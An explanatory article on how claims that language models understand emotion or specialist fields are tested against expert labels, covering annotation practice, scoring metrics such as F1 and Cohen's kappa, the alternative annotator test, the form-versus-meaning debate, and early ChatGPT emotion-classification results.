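# Do ChatGPT-Style Models Understand Emotion and Specialist Text? How the Claim Is Tested Against Expert Labels

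## What does it mean to say that a model understands emotion or a specialist field?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to predict text and can answer written instructions. Many researchers have asked whether such a model understands emotion, or a specialist field such as finance or counselling, and most of them test this in the same way. They collect texts that people have already sorted into categories, have the model sort the same texts, and count the matches, usually correcting for matches expected by chance. In claims based on these tests, "understand" can mean several things, some of which go far beyond sorting texts the way people do.

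A programmer might write to a colleague, "Great, the build broke again." (A build turns source code into a working program.) To label the emotion in this message, a model receives it with an instruction and a list of emotion words, and returns one or more words from the list. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024) prints the full instruction given to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The instruction told the model that it was an emotionally intelligent and empathetic agent, asked for every emotion the writer expressed, and limited its answers to eleven emotion words, from anger to trust, or "neutral" if no emotion was clear. Researchers call this a zero-shot instruction because it contains no worked examples. The list of permitted words is the label set. An annotator is the person or model that assigns the labels, and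 an expert label comes from someone trained in the relevant field.

A sensible reader would probably pick anger for the build message from those eleven words, perhaps with pessimism. Joy is an easy mistake because "great" usually goes with good news, and only the rest of the sentence shows the sarcasm.

A ChatGPT-style model processes every question in the same way, which Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe in *Understanding Large Language Models*. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Successive layers then adjust those numbers based on the surrounding text. For example, the numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Developers train the model to make these predictions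 on vast amounts of unlabelled text, then train it further on examples of instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. The model labels emotion by making the same kind of prediction. After reading the instruction, the list of labels and the message, it may give "anger" a higher probability than "joy" as the continuation.

### Categories, ratings and whose emotion it is

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) traces most emotion label sets to two theories of basic emotions. Paul Ekman proposed six: surprise, happiness, anger, fear, disgust and sadness. Robert Plutchik proposed eight, in opposing pairs: joy and sadness, anger and fear, trust and disgust, anticipation and surprise. Other psychologists place each emotion on scales instead of naming categories. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from calm to excited, and some researchers add dominance,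 roughly how far the person feels in control. The build message would score low on valence and somewhere in the middle on arousal. Annotators might well disagree about dominance, because the writer is helpless to fix the build but composed enough to joke about it.

A model's score for emotion recognition depends on the label set, which partly decides which answers count as correct. Niu and colleagues used three collections of texts, with 7, 11 and 28 labels. The smallest set, from a survey of emotional experiences across cultures, has Ekman's six emotions without surprise, plus shame and guilt. On that list, the build message almost has to be labelled anger. The longest list, for comments on the discussion site Reddit, has anger but also annoyance, disappointment and disapproval, so a model that answers "anger" may be marked wrong. Longer lists let annotators describe a feeling more exactly,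 but annotators also agree with each other less when they use them.

The score also measures agreement with somebody's view of the text. The programmer may have felt angry, wearily amused, or nothing much, but a reader can only infer an emotion from the words. Most emotion datasets record the reader's view, with labels from outside annotators who are often paid online workers. Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the writer's emotion, but the model had no more access to the writer than any other reader did.

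To get closer to what writers felt, Shu and colleagues gathered more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people had named their own feeling, typically after "I feel" or "I am". They blanked out the emotion word and had 14 models fill the gap. In one post, the missing word is "afraid", because the writer has just got a part in a film and the director does not know they have never acted. The models seldom found the exact word, though some often identified the basic emotions underneath it. A word the writer chose is better evidence of what they felt than a stranger's guess. But the method covers only feelings that people state outright, so it would have left out the sarcastic programmer.

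### From the expected label to the feeling itself

If the model answers "anger" and the annotators agree, how much understanding this shows depends on what "understanding" requires. The table lists five requirements, from weakest to strongest.

| Demand | With the broken build | Can a labelling test reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the expected label | The model answers "anger" | Yes, directly |
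| Giving it for the right reason | The answer rests on the clash between "great" and "broke again", and would change if the news were good | Only if researchers add texts in which the telltale word points the wrong way |
| Applying the idea to new cases | The model also catches "Lovely, another all-day meeting", and can write such a line itself | In part: unseen texts test recognition, but not use |
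| Acting on it well | The model's reply helps the programmer | No |
| Feeling it | The model has something like irritation of its own | No |

The order is rough. A toddler feels anger long before learning the word, and a reply can comfort someone even if there is no feeling behind it.

The gap between giving the expected label and having the right reason causes the most trouble in practice, because very different processes can produce the same score. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Machine understanding* with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One is a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. The other computes the distance from Newton's law, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding is nothing more than a good score, the table understands falling objects better, but anyone who treats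 the score only as evidence of something inside the system will prefer the equation. The equation is also more useful in practice because it can give an answer for times that are missing from the table. Chen and colleagues add that AI researchers tend to treat scores as evidence, since the abilities these researchers claim go far beyond the questions on the test.

A labelling test does not measure whether a model acts well. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer divided emotional intelligence into four domains, and Shu and colleagues hold that a model's written output can be evidence on two of them: perceiving the emotion a person expresses, and inferring from the circumstances what that person is probably going through. A chatbot that prescribes medication for anxiety, one of the cases Chen and colleagues raise, would need much more than these two abilities.

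Some philosophers hold that certain things cannot be understood without feeling. Stephen Turner's example, quoted by Chen and colleagues, is a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The daughter knows the word, but in her mother's view she lacks the experience. Researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience. Most writers on AI who raise this requirement either reject it or argue that machines do not understand because they have no experience. Agreement with expert labels is not evidence either way about whether a model feels anything.

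### Understanding a specialist field

The same demands apply to specialist text, where the categories also belong to a profession. In the sense these tests can examine, understanding a field means applying its categories as practitioners do. Economists, for instance, sort central bank statements into "hawkish" ones, which lean toward higher interest rates, and "dovish" ones, which lean toward lower rates. Most readers would take "Job gains have remained strong" as good news, but an economist may read it as a sign that wages and prices will keep rising, and so as a hint of higher rates. Classifying the sentence correctly depends on knowing how central banks respond to a strong labour market, because its tone alone suggests the wrong category.

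A model that can define such a category may still fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Doctoral students in economics wrote true and false examples for game theory, and behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts for biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Yet on concepts they had defined correctly, the models made 55% as many mistakes in classifying examples as they would have by guessing, and they failed about 40% of the time when they had to write or edit an example. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the reasoning behind the experiment still applies. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things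 in a few predictable ways, so somebody who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one. If models misunderstand things in other ways, a question that separates competent people from incompetent ones may not do so for models.

Professional exams raise the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam and ask whether it therefore understands law. A law graduate's score indicates years of study and an ability to handle cases that the exam leaves out. Researchers would have to show separately that a model's score indicates the same ability.

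### The dispute over form and meaning

These questions build on an older one, whether a program that learns from text can understand anything. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known case that it cannot in *Climbing towards NLU*. They separate form, the marks or sounds of language, from meaning, which they define as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*. The relation contains pairs (*e*, *i*) of an expression *e* and an intention *i* that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. They argue that a program trained only on text sees expressions but never intentions, so it cannot learn the relation, however much text it gets.

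In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands chat by telegraph while a clever octopus taps the cable. The octopus knows no English but learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in one person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, "Cool idea, great job!" is a good enough reply. But when she is running from a bear with only a couple of sticks and asks how to defend herself, the octopus cannot give a useful answer because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" to real sticks or bears. Such an octopus could presumably also learn to reply "Ugh, sorry" to a message about a broken build.

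Bender and Koller apply their argument only to systems that learn from form alone, a limit that matters for labelling tests. They grant that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from data in which people have marked how pieces of text relate to each other. A model further trained on emotion labels has had similar data, and ChatGPT-style models have all learned from human ratings as well. But Bender and Koller write that one may still say such a system reliably finds instances of a relation without understanding the text.

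Lupyan (2025) takes the other side in *Large language models have learned to use language*, writing "What counts is use!" Lupyan's example is a five-year-old who speaks well but cannot draw a grammatical tree, and nobody doubts that the child knows the language. Models now hold conversations that people cannot tell from human ones, which is the test the octopus was supposed to fail. Bender and Koller had already objected to the idea that meaning is use, at least on this reading. For them, "use" means conveying intentions to real people in the real world, and the pattern of words in a body of text is only a trace of that. On either reading, picking a word from a list of eleven is a very limited use of language.

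*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023), published soon after ChatGPT appeared, reports a 2022 poll that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense; 51% said yes and 49% no. Mitchell and Krakauer doubt some of the tests used to measure understanding. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments, but researchers found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they removed this clue, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer also point out that a person who understands "tickle" connects the word to a sensation, while a model can connect it only to other words. Still, they suggest that if large-scale statistical patterns function as concepts, models may have a new, nonhuman form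 of understanding.

The main reply since then has come from looking inside the models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the findings no longer fit the view that models track only surface statistics. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in a Claude model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When they raised this activity far above its normal range, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz count this as a simple level of understanding, in which one concept unites the many ways a thing can appear. They place a grasp of facts above it, and a grasp of the principles that connect facts higher still. They also stress that models still use crude rules of thumb alongside these mechanisms. If so, a model might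 label one sarcastic message using something like a concept of sarcasm and the next using the word "broke", and its score would be the same.

A well-chosen test of behaviour alone can also count against the surface-statistics view. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to five models without sample sentences, so following the rules meant writing text unlike anything common in the training data. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model. They claim that this shows abstraction from meaning, but explicitly do not claim understanding equal to a human's. Neither result establishes the link to a speaker's intentions that Bender and Koller require, and in October 2026 the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the field as "deeply divided".

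For users of these systems, why people care about understanding may matter more than who wins the debate over whether models have it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, propose that people ask whether somebody understands a subject because they need to know whom to rely on and have seen only a little of that person's work, usually under routine conditions. They treat understanding as a sign that the person's competence will hold when conditions change, and erratic failure outside the routine as evidence against understanding. On this view, a labelling test provides more evidence about understanding the more its texts differ from those the model already handles well.

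## How is expert-labelled text made, and how is a model scored against it?

A labelling test needs texts whose correct categories people have already agreed on, and reaching that agreement takes several people and several rounds of work. If a hospital wants to know whether a model can spot distress in patients' messages, it first needs messages that trained staff have labelled "distressed" or "neutral", and it needs to know how far to trust those labels. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, compiled the recommended procedure from textbooks and earlier projects, then checked how closely published datasets follow it.

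### From raw texts to gold labels

The first step is to choose texts that resemble the ones the model will meet in use and that contain the category being studied often enough to study it. These aims conflict when a category is rare, as most emotions are. In DailyDialog, a widely used collection of everyday conversations, 83% of the utterances are labelled "neutral", and the most common label outnumbers the rarest by 1,156 to 1, according to *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026). A hospital that draws 100 messages at random may get only a handful that express distress. If it deliberately adds more, it learns more about distress, but the proportions no longer match those in the clinic, and several common scores depend on the proportions.

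The next step is to write a codebook, which lists the labels and the rules for choosing between them. Two people can't apply the label "distressed" consistently until someone decides whether it covers "I haven't slept since the scan", where the patient names no feeling, or an angry complaint about parking. Codebooks for complex projects can run to many pages, while instructions for crowdworkers usually fit on the screen where they do the labelling. Klie and colleagues warn that the wording of the instructions can bias the labels.

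The researchers then try the codebook on a small batch of texts, preferably difficult ones, and rewrite it where people disagree. Klie and colleagues advise having project leaders or experts do the first rounds, then having the eventual labellers take over until no questions remain. The handover matters because experts can fill gaps in a codebook with knowledge they have never written down. A nurse, for example, might mark the message about the scan as distressed without noticing that no rule covers it.

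Annotators also need training, in which they go through the codebook and discuss unclear cases. A review of earlier studies found that annotators agreed more when their training was more intensive. Experts benefit too, since they may know their field well but not the project's rules.

Two or more annotators then label the same texts independently, because if they conferred, their agreement would partly reflect who was more persuasive. Project leaders usually hand out the texts in batches and check each batch before releasing the next. They may include texts with known answers to catch careless work, and they may have annotators relabel some early batches, because annotators' habits change with practice.

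The researchers can now measure how often the annotators gave the same label. High agreement shows that the procedure gives stable results, but the results may still be wrong. If a codebook told annotators to mark every message with an exclamation mark as distressed, they would agree almost perfectly, but the labels would be useless. Low agreement is harder to interpret because it may come from a vague codebook, careless annotators, or texts that support more than one reading. Some researchers study such disagreement for its own sake.

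Finally, projects have to settle disagreements between annotators, and most do so by majority vote. Others ask a senior annotator to decide, or have the annotators discuss the text until they agree. A few use a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable annotators, though Klie and colleagues found only three datasets that reported doing so. The resulting label is called the gold label, but it can be wrong. By one estimate, up to 30% of the labels in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, are wrong. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers recheck a sample of the finished labels and publish the error rate.

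Many projects skip some of these steps. Of 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 reported that people had labelled or checked the data. Klie and colleagues judged quality management to be subpar in about 30% of the works. Few publications mentioned training or a trial round, and many reported an agreement figure without interpreting it.

### What experts add, and what they cost

Crowdworkers are good enough for many tasks, and several studies have found that their labels match those of experts. Experts are needed when the right label depends on knowledge that is not in the text, as when an economist takes news of strong hiring as a hint of higher interest rates. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, also doubt that crowdworkers can judge supportive conversation well. Crowdworkers tend not to read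 complicated guidelines. Most lay people also write only moderately empathic messages when researchers ask them to comfort somebody, so they may not recognise a better message.

The word "expert" covers very different people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses ten existing datasets. Its experts include researchers who had published papers on summarisation, who rated summaries, and graduate students, who compared chatbot conversations. An expert label deserves more trust when the annotator's training matches the judgement, and readers can check this only if the researchers describe their annotators.

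Expert labels take a lot of skilled labour. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, three experts each made 1,050 judgements to cover 200 conversations. Many projects can afford only one expert, so they can't measure how far experts agree. Other projects reuse existing labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 200 texts from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, choosing only datasets with full guidelines and labels on which experts had reached consensus. They recruited no new annotators for comparison, because they reasoned that crowdworkers might lack the knowledge and that it would be unfair to compare new recruits with the highly qualified people who had made the original labels.

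### Scoring the model

Say the hospital's experts have settled on gold labels for 100 messages, 80 neutral and 20 distressed. The model labels the same messages, and the researchers count how often each combination of expert label and model label occurs.

| | Experts: neutral | Experts: distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: neutral | 78 | 16 | 94 |
| Model: distressed | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

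Accuracy is the share of messages on which the model matches the gold label, here 82 out of 100. When each text has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy. The model's score is only two points higher than the 80% a program would get by answering "neutral" to every message.

Precision and recall describe how well the model handles one category. Precision is the share of the model's "distressed" labels that are correct, 4 out of 6. Recall is the share of distressed messages that the model finds, 4 out of 20. A model can easily do well on one of these by sacrificing the other. It can flag only the most blatant case, or flag everything. The F1 score therefore combines them as a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two:

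F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.31 for distress and 0.90 for neutral messages. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, so the 20 distressed messages count as much as the 80 neutral ones. Weighted F1 averages the two scores in proportion to the size of each category.

Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky matches. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

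κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

To find *p*ₑ, the researchers assume the experts and the model assign labels at their usual rates but without regard to the text. The experts label 80% of messages "neutral" and the model labels 94% "neutral", so both would apply that label by chance to 0.80 × 0.94 = 75.2% of messages. Both would apply "distressed" to 0.20 × 0.06 = 1.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 76.4%, and the model's actual agreement with the experts, 82%, is only a little higher.

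| Measure | Calculation for the model | Model | Always "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (78 + 4) / 100 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Precision for distress | 4 / 6 | 0.67 | undefined |
| Recall for distress | 4 / 20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| F1 for distress | (2 × 4) / (6 + 20) | 0.31 | 0 |
| F1 for neutral | (2 × 78) / (94 + 80) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | (0.308 + 0.897) / 2 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.8 × 0.897 + 0.2 × 0.308 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
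| Cohen's kappa | (0.82 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) | 0.24 | 0 |

Depending on the metric, the same answers score anywhere from 0.24 to 0.82, although the model misses 16 of the 20 distressed patients. Weighted F1 is close to accuracy because neutral messages dominate both, and Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found no clear reason to prefer it. On DailyDialog, a real dataset, Ben Khalifa and colleagues measured a weighted F1 of 0.77 for one model, Qwen-32B, but a macro-F1 of 0.41. The weighted figure alone doesn't show how poorly the model identified fear, for which its F1 was 0.13.

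Even "macro-F1" is ambiguous. Some researchers average the F1 scores of the categories, as in the table. Others average precision and recall over the categories and then combine the two averages, which would give the hospital's model 0.66 instead of 0.60. Opitz notes that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Fewer than a quarter of 42 recent papers describing text classification competitions printed a formula, and one competing team learned too late that the organisers had used the other version.

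The choice of measure can also change which system wins. In a 2017 competition to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the organisers ranked 37 systems by macro-recall, the average of a system's recall scores for the three categories. Among the top eight, the fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy, and its recall was more even across the categories than that of either joint winner.

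Scores also change with the mix of texts, even if the model stays the same. If the hospital moved its model to a crisis line where half the messages are distressed, and the model still found 20% of those and 97.5% of the neutral ones, its accuracy would fall from 82% to 59% and its precision for distress would rise from 0.67 to 0.89. Of the measures here, only recall is unaffected, so Opitz suggests reporting recall for each category when there are few categories.

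Kappa began as a measure of agreement between two people. Researchers can use it on a classifier by treating the model and the gold labels as two annotators, a use that *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) traces to work from 2007. It has several relatives:

- Weighted kappa suits ordered scales, because a near miss, such as 4 for 5, costs less than a distant one. F1 makes no such distinction and can mislead on ratings.
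- Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, provided that every text gets the same number of labels.
- Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and works with any number of annotators, missing labels, and ordered or continuous scales.

### The human ceiling

No general threshold determines whether a macro-F1 of 0.60 is good enough for the hospital. Human annotators don't always match the majority vote either, so even a competent one would score below 1. How far below depends on the task, and researchers need to know that before they can tell a good score from a poor one.

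On a common scale, a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 is "fair", between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate", and above 0.6 "substantial". Kumar and colleagues consider such bands arbitrary and instead judge a model against the agreement between experts on each question. The typical kappa between two of their experts was 0.76 when they judged whether a reply explored the other person's feelings, but 0.29 when they judged whether it conveyed an understanding of those feelings. A model with a kappa of 0.30 would be far below the experts on the first question and level with them on the second.

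Without such a standard, a low score is hard to interpret. Tseng and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the expert labels on 84.5% of the texts in one legal dataset and on 44.5% in another. The model may have been worse at the second task, but individual lawyers might also have matched the agreed labels less often there. The published accuracies do not show whether they would.

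A model can exceed the agreement between two experts without being better than either, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for that agreement. Suppose three experts each give the right label 80% of the time, with two labels to choose from and independent mistakes. Any two of them agree on 68% of texts. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, since the other two usually outvote one person's mistake. A model that is also right 80% of the time will match this vote on about 74% of texts, and so appear to beat the experts when it is only as good as they are. The comparison by Kumar and colleagues somewhat favours the model in this way, since they compared experts with each other in pairs but compared the model with the median of three experts' ratings. A fair comparison has to measure the model and each human against the same people's labels.

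### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned such a comparison into a formal six-step procedure for deciding whether a model may replace a human annotator. They assume that no independent gold labels exist, so the collective judgment of a group of annotators is the best available guide to the right answer.

1. At least three people label the same random sample of texts, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels it as well.
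2. The researchers set one person aside. For each text, they calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person they set aside.
3. They calculate *ρ*ᶠ, the share of texts on which the model did at least as well as that person, and *ρ*ʰ, the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. A tie counts towards both.
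4. They run a paired t-test of whether *ρ*ᶠ is greater than *ρ*ʰ − *ε*. The allowance *ε* favours the model, because its labels are cheaper. If the difference is statistically significant, the model "wins" against that person.
5. They repeat this for every other person and apply a correction for running several related tests, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%.
6. If the model wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

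If Anna, one of the hospital's experts, ties with the model on 82 of the 100 messages, is closer to her colleagues on 12, and is further from them on 6, then *ρ*ᶠ is 0.88 and *ρ*ʰ is 0.94. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2, the model wins against Anna (*p* < 0.001), although she did better. With 0.1, it does not win (*p* ≈ 0.17), because 100 messages are too few to be sure that the true gap is below 0.1.

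Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the allowance the researchers choose. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The recommended allowance is also largest where the annotators are most expert. This is reasonable for a researcher on a budget, since expert time is expensive, but it weakens a pass as evidence of understanding, because a model can pass while agreeing with the experts noticeably less than they agree with each other.

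Lopsided data cause a different problem. Suppose only 10 of the 100 messages were distressed and three experts agreed on every label. The program that labels everything "neutral" would tie with each expert on 90 messages and lose on 10, a gap of 0.1. With an allowance of 0.2, it would pass against all three. Calderon and colleagues point out this flaw themselves and propose weighting each text by how rare its majority label is, so that both categories count equally. The gap then grows to 0.5, and the program fails.

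The choice of annotators matters just as much. If they are careless, a mediocre model may look like a good replacement for them, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and to lower the allowance if they agreed poorly. They also offer a version of the test for projects with a single expert, in which the model and non-experts compete to match the expert's labels. A model can pass this version by beating weak competitors, so passing is little evidence that its labels are close to the expert's.

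Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models from 2024. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of instruction. The results varied with what the annotators were judging. In one dataset, experts had answered ten questions about replies to young queer people seeking support. Every model passed on whether the reply was sensitive, but none passed on four of the other questions. The failed questions often called for more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of context.

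The test also requires the same people to label all the texts, which many projects cannot arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed that requirement. Researchers repeatedly draw a random sample of texts with three human labels each, replace one label per text with the model's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the experts' disagreement. If the experts' alpha is 0.60, for example, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may drop to about 0.56.

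This margin shrinks as human agreement rises, which makes the test stricter. On a dataset about loneliness, three human labels gave an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one with a label from the best of 11 models lowered it to 0.61. No model passed on that dataset, but all 11 passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews. Over 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the 18 models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairings with a standard instruction, and in 47% when each used the instruction that suited it best. Eleven of the 18 were small models with freely available weights, which pulled the overall rate down. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.

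Omar and colleagues also ran simulations, in which a program that labelled at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1. They therefore recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Some emotion data fall short of that. When Ben Khalifa and colleagues had four people relabel utterances from EmoryNLP, a collection of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the average kappa was 0.14, counting the original label as a fifth annotator.

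No version of the test can detect mistakes that the model and the humans share. If the hospital's experts tend to mistake a frightened patient's jokes for good spirits, and the model does too, the model will pass and both will keep overlooking the fear in such patients.

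## How well do ChatGPT-style models name the emotion in a text?

The first broad tests of ChatGPT, in 2023, mostly compared its score with that of a specialised system rather than with the human ceiling. The specialised system was usually a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled texts from the same dataset. ChatGPT came close to such systems at telling positive texts from negative ones but did much worse when it had to name an emotion. By late 2026, newer models had closed most of that gap when choosing from short lists of broad emotions, though not on every dataset.

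### The first tests of ChatGPT

The widest early test came from Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, who gave the model 25 language tasks, from spam detection to school mathematics, and analysed more than 49,000 responses. OpenAI had not yet opened an official interface for programs, so they sent most of their questions through an unofficial one, using up to 20 accounts. They measured how far ChatGPT fell short of the best specialised system on each task:

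loss = 100% × (best system's score − ChatGPT's score) / best system's score

ChatGPT trailed on all 25 tasks, by 25.5% on average. The average gap was 12.8% on the 17 tasks unrelated to emotion and 52.6% on the eight that Kocoń and colleagues classed as emotional.

Five of those eight tasks use the GoEmotions dataset, so the 52.6% mostly reflects performance on that dataset. GoEmotions holds about 58,000 English Reddit comments, each labelled by three or five people from a pool of 82, according to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026). Its 28 labels are 27 emotions plus "neutral". Kocoń and colleagues gave ChatGPT all 28 labels, asked which emotions each comment would arouse in most readers, and told it how many to choose. On 1,000 comments, ChatGPT reached a macro-F1 of 0.26, compared with 0.53 for the best specialised system.

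GPT-4 scored slightly lower on the same questions, at 0.23, but the difference means little. In the full test set of 5,427 comments, the rarest label applies to only six, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them. Each label contributes 1/28 of the macro-F1, so a single comment could move the score by up to 0.036, which is more than the 0.025 gap between the models.

ChatGPT's losses on the main sentiment and emotion tasks tended to be larger when it had more labels to choose from:

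| Task in the test by Kocoń and colleagues | Labels | ChatGPT, macro-F1 | Best specialised system | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of English tweets | 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 12% |
| Sentiment of Polish reviews | 4 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 42% |
| Sentiment and emotion in Polish opinions | 11 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 22% |
| Emoji that fits a tweet | 20 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 44% |
| GoEmotions | 28 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 52% |

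The Polish reviews are an exception to this pattern, partly because of how the instruction was worded. A better instruction raised ChatGPT's score on them to 0.59, which would reduce the loss to about 23%. On GoEmotions, ChatGPT's scores stayed low, between 0.22 and 0.26, even with four rewritten instructions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?*, where they called ChatGPT a "universal and well-behaved sentiment analyzer". The main reason is that their tasks were easier. They compared ChatGPT with a fine-tuned BERT and with the best published systems on seven tasks and 17 datasets. ChatGPT correctly classified 93.1% of 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, against 95.5% for BERT and 97.5% for the best system. But it beat BERT by about ten points when judging opinions about particular features of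 restaurants and laptops in sentences with negation (such as "not") or speculation (such as "might").

They also described their study as a test of how well ChatGPT understands emotions, but it did not have to name an emotion in any of the seven tasks. In two tasks, tested on a sample of 100 examples, it had to find the passage that gave the cause of an emotion. When the passage expressing the emotion was already marked, ChatGPT's F1 was 0.74, against 0.69 for a specialised system. When it had to find both the emotion and the cause, it scored 0.52 against 0.65.

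Some problems related to emotion suited ChatGPT better. In *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*, Amin, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4 with two small networks trained on each task. They used 34 setups covering 13 problems, including toxic comments, stress, personality and sarcasm. The network built on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, did best overall. For emotions, the models saw two texts and had to say which expressed more joy, fear, anger or sadness, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 chose correctly in 78.5% of the pairs for joy, against 75.4% for the RoBERTa system, and it also led on anger and sadness but not on fear. The RoBERTa system had only 786 to 1,147 training texts per emotion. The task is also easier than labelling in one respect, because the instruction already names the emotion.

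*ChatGPT vs. Human Annotators* (Aldeen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's labels with those of human experts on ten datasets with differing numbers of categories. ChatGPT agreed with the experts on 78.2% of texts on average, with 95.9% on banking queries and 57.5% on emotions. GPT-4 averaged 79.2% and GPT-3.5 74.6%. These are accuracies, so they aren't directly comparable with the macro-F1 scores of Kocoń and colleagues. But the 38-point gap between banking and emotion, with the same model and the same measure, suggests that the low emotion score was due to the task.

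### Why the emotion scores were low

A bank customer's message that a card has not arrived has a clear subject, but a Reddit comment such as "They cancelled it again" could express annoyance, disappointment, disapproval or sadness, all of which are labels in GoEmotions. Long lists of labels lower scores outside emotion as well. *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten text classification tasks and concluded that ChatGPT's accuracy fell significantly as the number of labels grew. In one of the studies it covered, on health misinformation, accuracy dropped from 80% to 33% when "unsure" was allowed as an answer alongside "yes" and "no", presumably because "unsure" could compete with either of the others.

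Short texts make the task harder. One GoEmotions comment reads only "You're welcome". The human label was gratitude, and ChatGPT answered neutral. Kocoń and colleagues remark that the answer depends on whether the person meant it or said it automatically, and two words aren't enough to tell. Amin and colleagues found some evidence that longer texts helped. In detecting stress, GPT-4 was right on 93.3% of full Reddit posts, against 89.9% for the RoBERTa system, but on post titles it was right on 89.5%, against 96.8%. GPT-4's advantage on full posts disappears if stressed and unstressed posts count equally, with average recall of 78.6% for GPT-4 and 86.2% for the RoBERTa system.

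Many of ChatGPT's answers were also reasonable but did not match the dataset's labels. For the comment "That's how you know they're happy," ChatGPT chose "realization" and "satisfaction", while the dataset's labels were "excitement" and "neutral". "Satisfaction" was not one of the available labels. "Realization" describes the comment at least as well as "excitement" does, but it received no credit.

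To see how common such cases were, Kocoń and colleagues had a psychologist and a linguist, both experienced at labelling emotion, examine 100 random GoEmotions comments for which ChatGPT's labels differed from the dataset's.

| What the experts accepted | Share of the 100 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Both labels | 45% |
| Only ChatGPT's label | 28% |
| Only the dataset's label | 16% |
| Neither label | 8% |
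| Could not judge the comment | 3% |

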